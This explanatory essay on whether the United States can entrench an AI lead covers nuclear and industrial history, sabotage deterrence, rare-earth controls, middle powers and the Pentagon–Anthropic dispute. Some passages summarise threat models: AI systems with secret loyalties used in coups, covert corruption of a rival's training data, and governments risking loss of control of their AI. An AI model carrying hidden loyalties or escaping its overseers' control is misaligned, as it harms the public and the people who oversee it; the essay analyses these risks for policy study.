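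The American nuclear monopoly brought few concessions. Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes how Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to make Soviet negotiators easier to deal with in London in September 1945, but they gave him nothing. The Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had the bomb. The American stockpile was also small, with nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2017 that nuclear weapons are generally good at deterring attacks but poor at forcing other countries to make concessions.

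The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did give the country time for other projects. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, called the years before a rival had such weapons America's "years of opportunity". The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) that American officials took a calculated risk by spending on economic recovery abroad while relying on the bomb to make up for a smaller army. By August 1949 the Marshall Plan was rebuilding western Europe, and the United States and its allies had signed the NATO treaty, forming an alliance that has lasted more than 75 years.

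America's lead after the Second World War is the most encouraging precedent for making a lead last, but it depended on much more than the bomb. The United States then made close to half the world's manufactured goods, and it gave most Marshall Plan aid as grants. China now manufactures more than the United States, and the American AI exports programme is meant to sell products. Congress also ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

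The atomic bomb is a limited comparison for AI because a country with a few bombs can do much of what a country with hundreds can. A rival's first good AI model doesn't close the gap in the same way, because the leader may have a better one by then. AI is also useful every day in hospitals and offices, whereas the bomb was valuable to governments mainly as a deterrent.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

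Britain's attempt to protect its industrial lead is more relevant to the economic side of the argument. From 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth, and it later extended the ban to other kinds of machinery. Skilled workers could not legally leave to practise their trades abroad until 1824. The government began licensing some machinery exports in 1825 and lifted the ban in 1843.

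People got round the ban from the start. The historian David Jeremy describes the laws and how people evaded them in his article *Damming the Flood* (1977). The best-known case is Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the designs before sailing to America in 1789. He had machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine they copied.

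Britain stayed ahead for a long time, and access to machines doesn't explain it. In 1910 anyone could buy British machinery, yet a 1987 paper by the economist Gregory Clark found that a British cotton mill worker did about four times as much work as one in India, China, Japan or Greece. Historians still argue about why, but the pattern supports Jeffrey Ding's view that a country's skills and organisation can matter more than having the technology first.

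Lifting the ban also helped British engineering firms. Kristine Bruland's study of Norway's textile industry (1989) shows that they sold mills machines together with technical advice and skilled workers to set them up, rather like a full-stack export package. Gary Saxonhouse found that Japanese cotton mills bought most of their early spinning machines from one Lancashire firm, Platt Brothers. The Japanese mills remained good customers for decades, but they also became strong competitors, and the machine sales did not save the British cotton industry. In 1929 Platt Brothers paid for the rights to a loom developed by Sakichi Toyoda's company in Japan, and by the early 1930s Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain.

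The political argument over the ban resembles today's argument over chip exports. A. E. Musson showed in 1972 that Manchester's cotton manufacturers, who wanted free trade in most things, opposed free trade in machinery because it would help their foreign competitors. The machine makers wanted to sell abroad. Anthropic now wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia has pressed for permission to sell more of them to China.

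Slater could reproduce a spinning machine from memory, but nobody could do that with a modern chip factory, which needs thousands of specialised suppliers. Controls on chips may therefore work better than Britain's controls on machinery did. Models are harder to protect than chips because a company that sells access to a model also gives competitors outputs they can use to train their own, whereas selling cloth abroad did not teach foreigners to build a loom.

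## The risks of entrenching an advantage

A country that tries to make its AI lead permanent may fail and still do damage. Rivals may act before the advantage becomes permanent, and countries that rely on the leader's AI may lose control of their own policies. At home, a government or a few companies may gain too much power.

### Why a closing window is dangerous

War is costly, so two states can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational, well-informed states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to treat the other well, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance.

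A simplified version of Fearon's argument shows how much the balance has to shift to give the declining state a reason to fight. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and *W* in all later years combined. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p* and a later war with the lower probability *q*, and it would lose *c* from fighting either one. Fighting now is worth *p*(1 + *W*) − *c*. If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it everything today, worth 1, but will later concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, *qW* − *c*. The declining state therefore does better to fight now if (*p* − *q*)*W* is greater than 1 − *p*.

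If the later years are worth ten times as much as today and the declining state's chance of winning now is 40 percent, it fights if it expects that chance to fall below 34 percent. A war between nuclear powers could do more damage than everything at stake is worth, so even a large shift might not make fighting worthwhile. A declining nuclear power has more reason to consider sabotage or trade restrictions.

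In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera calls a fading advantage a "window of opportunity" and a growing weakness a "window of vulnerability". Japan faced both in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders expected their chances to get worse. They attacked Pearl Harbor although many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

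A steady seven-month American lead in AI gives China little reason to act now, because its position would be about the same next year. The danger grows if Chinese leaders believe the lead is about to become permanent. Anthropic's talk of "locking in" a lead, if they find it convincing, gives them a reason to act soon. The United States also has a reason to act early, since a government that expects its advantage to expire may press demands or take risks it would otherwise avoid.

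AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count missiles but can measure AI capabilities only roughly. A secret cyberattack might also have disabled weapons that a government thinks still work. Two states could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, because the rival could take countermeasures. Rendall and his co-authors reply that leaders who wrongly feared such a strike might still be quick to launch in a crisis.

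### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known proposal for managing this danger relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals will therefore try to stop the project, and each state, knowing this, should hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

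A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

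Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, this one is much weaker if no AI system could be decisive. But Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower its opponents without cancelling their nuclear deterrent. Bounded AI might provide the second, for example through a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power grid and water supply. They also describe a case in which an American project pulls ahead of China without reaching superintelligence, and Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation even though global power hardly changes.

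The cheaper kinds of sabotage would also remain tempting. If secret tampering delayed the leader's next model by three months, a seven-month lead would temporarily shrink to about four, probably at much lower cost than building more chips. The leader could retaliate, though, and losing the same number of chips would hurt China more because it has far fewer.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spare data centres that only run consumer services and to agree on inspections that identify the dangerous projects. Such inspections would give a leading country a way to prove that its aims are limited.

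### China's rare-earth controls

China's open retaliation has been economic. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, infrared equipment and ammunition. China also refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a separate group of metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, robots and weapons.

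China then began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. That dispute was more about trade than AI, but it showed how much damage the licences could do. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of rare-earth magnets.

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. It would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

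Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce when they met on 30 October. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept its April licences. For the same period, the United States suspended its ownership rule, which had made it harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy American technology through subsidiaries. China can therefore make entrenching a lead harmful to the United States, even without a decisive weapon. Some of that harm falls on the industries that an AI lead should help revive, because factory robots need magnets too.

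Using this weapon also hurts China, because its customers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of its leverage for the rest of the decade.

### What dependence costs other countries

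An entrenched American advantage would also affect countries that aren't competing for it. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) focuses on "AI middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which have capable governments and sizeable economies but can't afford to build frontier models alone. The United States and China together have most of the world's computing power and, by Winter-Levy and Leicht's count, employ 70 percent of the top machine-learning researchers.

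They think middle powers could end up with the harms of AI and few of the benefits. Criminals can use AI against any country, and foreign competitors can use it to take customers from a middle power's industries, but that country may lack the access to AI it needs to defend itself. In Britain, for example, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers who forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November 2026. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

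Access can also become a bargaining tool. Winter-Levy and Leicht cite reports that Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over a dispute about food safety standards. A temporary Commerce Department order in June 2026 made the concern more concrete by cutting foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models. An interruption does little damage while few hospitals or power grids depend on frontier AI, but it will do more as they come to rely on it.

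Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that a country can't stockpile AI because each query needs a working data centre. Open-weight models are an exception, but they become outdated, and a government that runs them will eventually need new chips.

A middle power could keep its access to frontier AI in three ways. It can ally closely with one of the two leading countries, as Britain is doing. It can buy from both, as Malaysia does, or it can try to build frontier AI itself. In each case, it will get better terms if it controls something the leaders need. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea and Japan have strong robotics industries, and India does a good deal of pharmaceutical research.

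Poorer countries have less to bargain with. The opinion article *Caught in the AI crossfire* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) warns that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become "data mines", testing grounds or customers for foreign surveillance systems. Data is a weak bargaining asset because a company that has copied it has little reason to keep paying. Winter-Levy and Leicht suggest that India should keep control of its large stores of professional data and offer access only through lasting partnerships. A poorer country would find that harder if it also needed the same company to build its data centres.

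### National AI systems

France and Canada have supported their own AI companies, Mistral and Cohere, partly as a fallback in case they lose access to foreign models. The European Union, South Korea and Britain are also building data centres within their borders that can run foreign models. This gives them more control over their data, but the chips still come through supply chains that the United States controls. Countries that build national models on Alibaba's Qwen, as Singapore has, reduce their dependence on American models by using Chinese ones.

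Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded national project could end up too far behind the frontier to find customers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers should instead compete to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies, and that they could even lead in doing so. This fits Jeffrey Ding's theory and would cost far less than training frontier models. But it requires reliable access to foreign models, so it works only if the leader doesn't use that access to demand concessions.

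A fallback model can be worth paying for even if it never beats the best American model. A government that could keep its tax office running on a slightly worse model would be in a stronger position to refuse an unreasonable demand. The fallback would only need to work well enough for a year or two, while the government found another supplier.

### The Manchester Compact

Other countries have also tried to influence the rules. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight and safety built in from the start. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that he wanted technology to be "global" and open-source, while others wanted it to be national and exclusive.

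Britain made a more developed proposal on 30 November 2026, when Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Britain would also offer other countries the help of its AI Security Institute.

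The compact would give countries without frontier laboratories some influence over safety, but its published aims don't guarantee them access to AI or protect them from being cut off. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to it at their summit in November 2027, though he acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act. Trump, whose government oversees most of the leading laboratories, has dismissed international guardrails. He wrote in September that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

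Britain can offer its tests, which American officials and companies might value because its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Britain is also moving closer to the United States while trying to restrain it. In September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported the partnership alongside his plans for the G20.

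### Whether one leader would be better than another

Defenders of an American lead can reply that most countries will depend on another country for AI, and that China would be a worse choice than the United States. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht points to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Countries that urgently needed roads or power plants accepted terms that hurt them badly later, partly because Western lenders' conditions were too demanding. Leicht thinks China could do the same with AI by offering to build quickly for governments that have left it too late. Courts and the press can also expose abuses by American companies, and China has no equivalent.

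The argument is persuasive for a country that must choose one supplier but weaker for one that can use both, since a supplier treats customers better when they can leave. If the United States succeeded in tying countries to its systems, it would have less reason to offer them good terms. Winter-Levy and Leicht want Washington to attract partners by promising not to exploit their dependence, but a president can easily break that promise, which is the commitment problem again. Allies can protect themselves by keeping a Chinese or domestic alternative available.

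### Power inside the leading country

A government that wants to watch millions of people or suppress a protest has always needed many officials, analysts and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. AI could do more of this work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies the main dangers as AI systems loyal only to a country's or company's leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable models. Most of its scenarios assume AI better than top human experts. Surveillance requires much less capable AI, because current models can already read and connect huge numbers of records.

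Trying to entrench a lead could make exclusive access more common. A government that fears theft or distillation has reason to confine the best models to a few trusted companies and agencies. That would keep the models from foreign rivals, but also from journalists, courts and smaller firms at home.

Companies could also gain too much power. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. If Washington protects a few laboratories from competition because the national lead depends on them, they will be harder to regulate.

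### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 concerned who controls AI inside the leading country. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance that AI makes possible.

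The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

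Hegseth argued that no supplier should have "veto power" over the Pentagon. On this view, elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that disagrees can turn down the contract. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware.

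Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

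On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude, even if its motives are good. Unlike Lin, who had seen retaliation, the majority saw a contract dispute, and noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike.

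Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government is right that a company's unelected executives shouldn't decide how a country fights. But Anthropic's two restrictions were ordinary contract terms, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract. By also trying to cut the company off from other customers, it gave other suppliers a reason not to object. A company can't restrain a government for long anyway if a competitor will accept the work. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier, which would also answer the objection that a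 private company is making the rules.

### If an authoritarian state led instead

People who want a long American lead worry most that an authoritarian government will entrench itself instead. They have good reason to think this would be worse. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, published its objections and won in one court, which a Chinese company could not expect to do against the Communist Party. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

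Short of superintelligence, though, China would face the same obstacles to entrenching a lead as the United States. If seven months isn't long enough for American companies to finish a drug or rebuild an industry, it wouldn't be long enough for Chinese ones either, and American laboratories would copy Chinese advances. China's larger manufacturing base would help it use a lead, but its shortage of chips makes it less likely to gain one soon.

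An American lead also does little for people in China. Chinese police don't need the world's best model to monitor citizens, and they can use models that match what the United States had seven months ago. A lead can do more to help other countries resist Chinese cyberattacks or military pressure, if the United States shares its defences with them.

Fear that the other side will win can also make almost any risk seem justified. Hendrycks and his co-authors think officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of their own systems. They contrast this with the first atomic test, when the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

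Preventing China from entrenching an advantage requires less of the United States than entrenching its own. It requires good models, secure networks, enough chips and allies who trust Washington, but not a lead that keeps growing. Beijing could tolerate this aim more easily, and it leaves allies room to keep alternatives. Export controls on chips serve both aims, so Chinese officials can't easily tell which one Washington is pursuing. If Washington stated the conditions under which it would relax the controls, they would have less reason to assume it wanted a lasting advantage.
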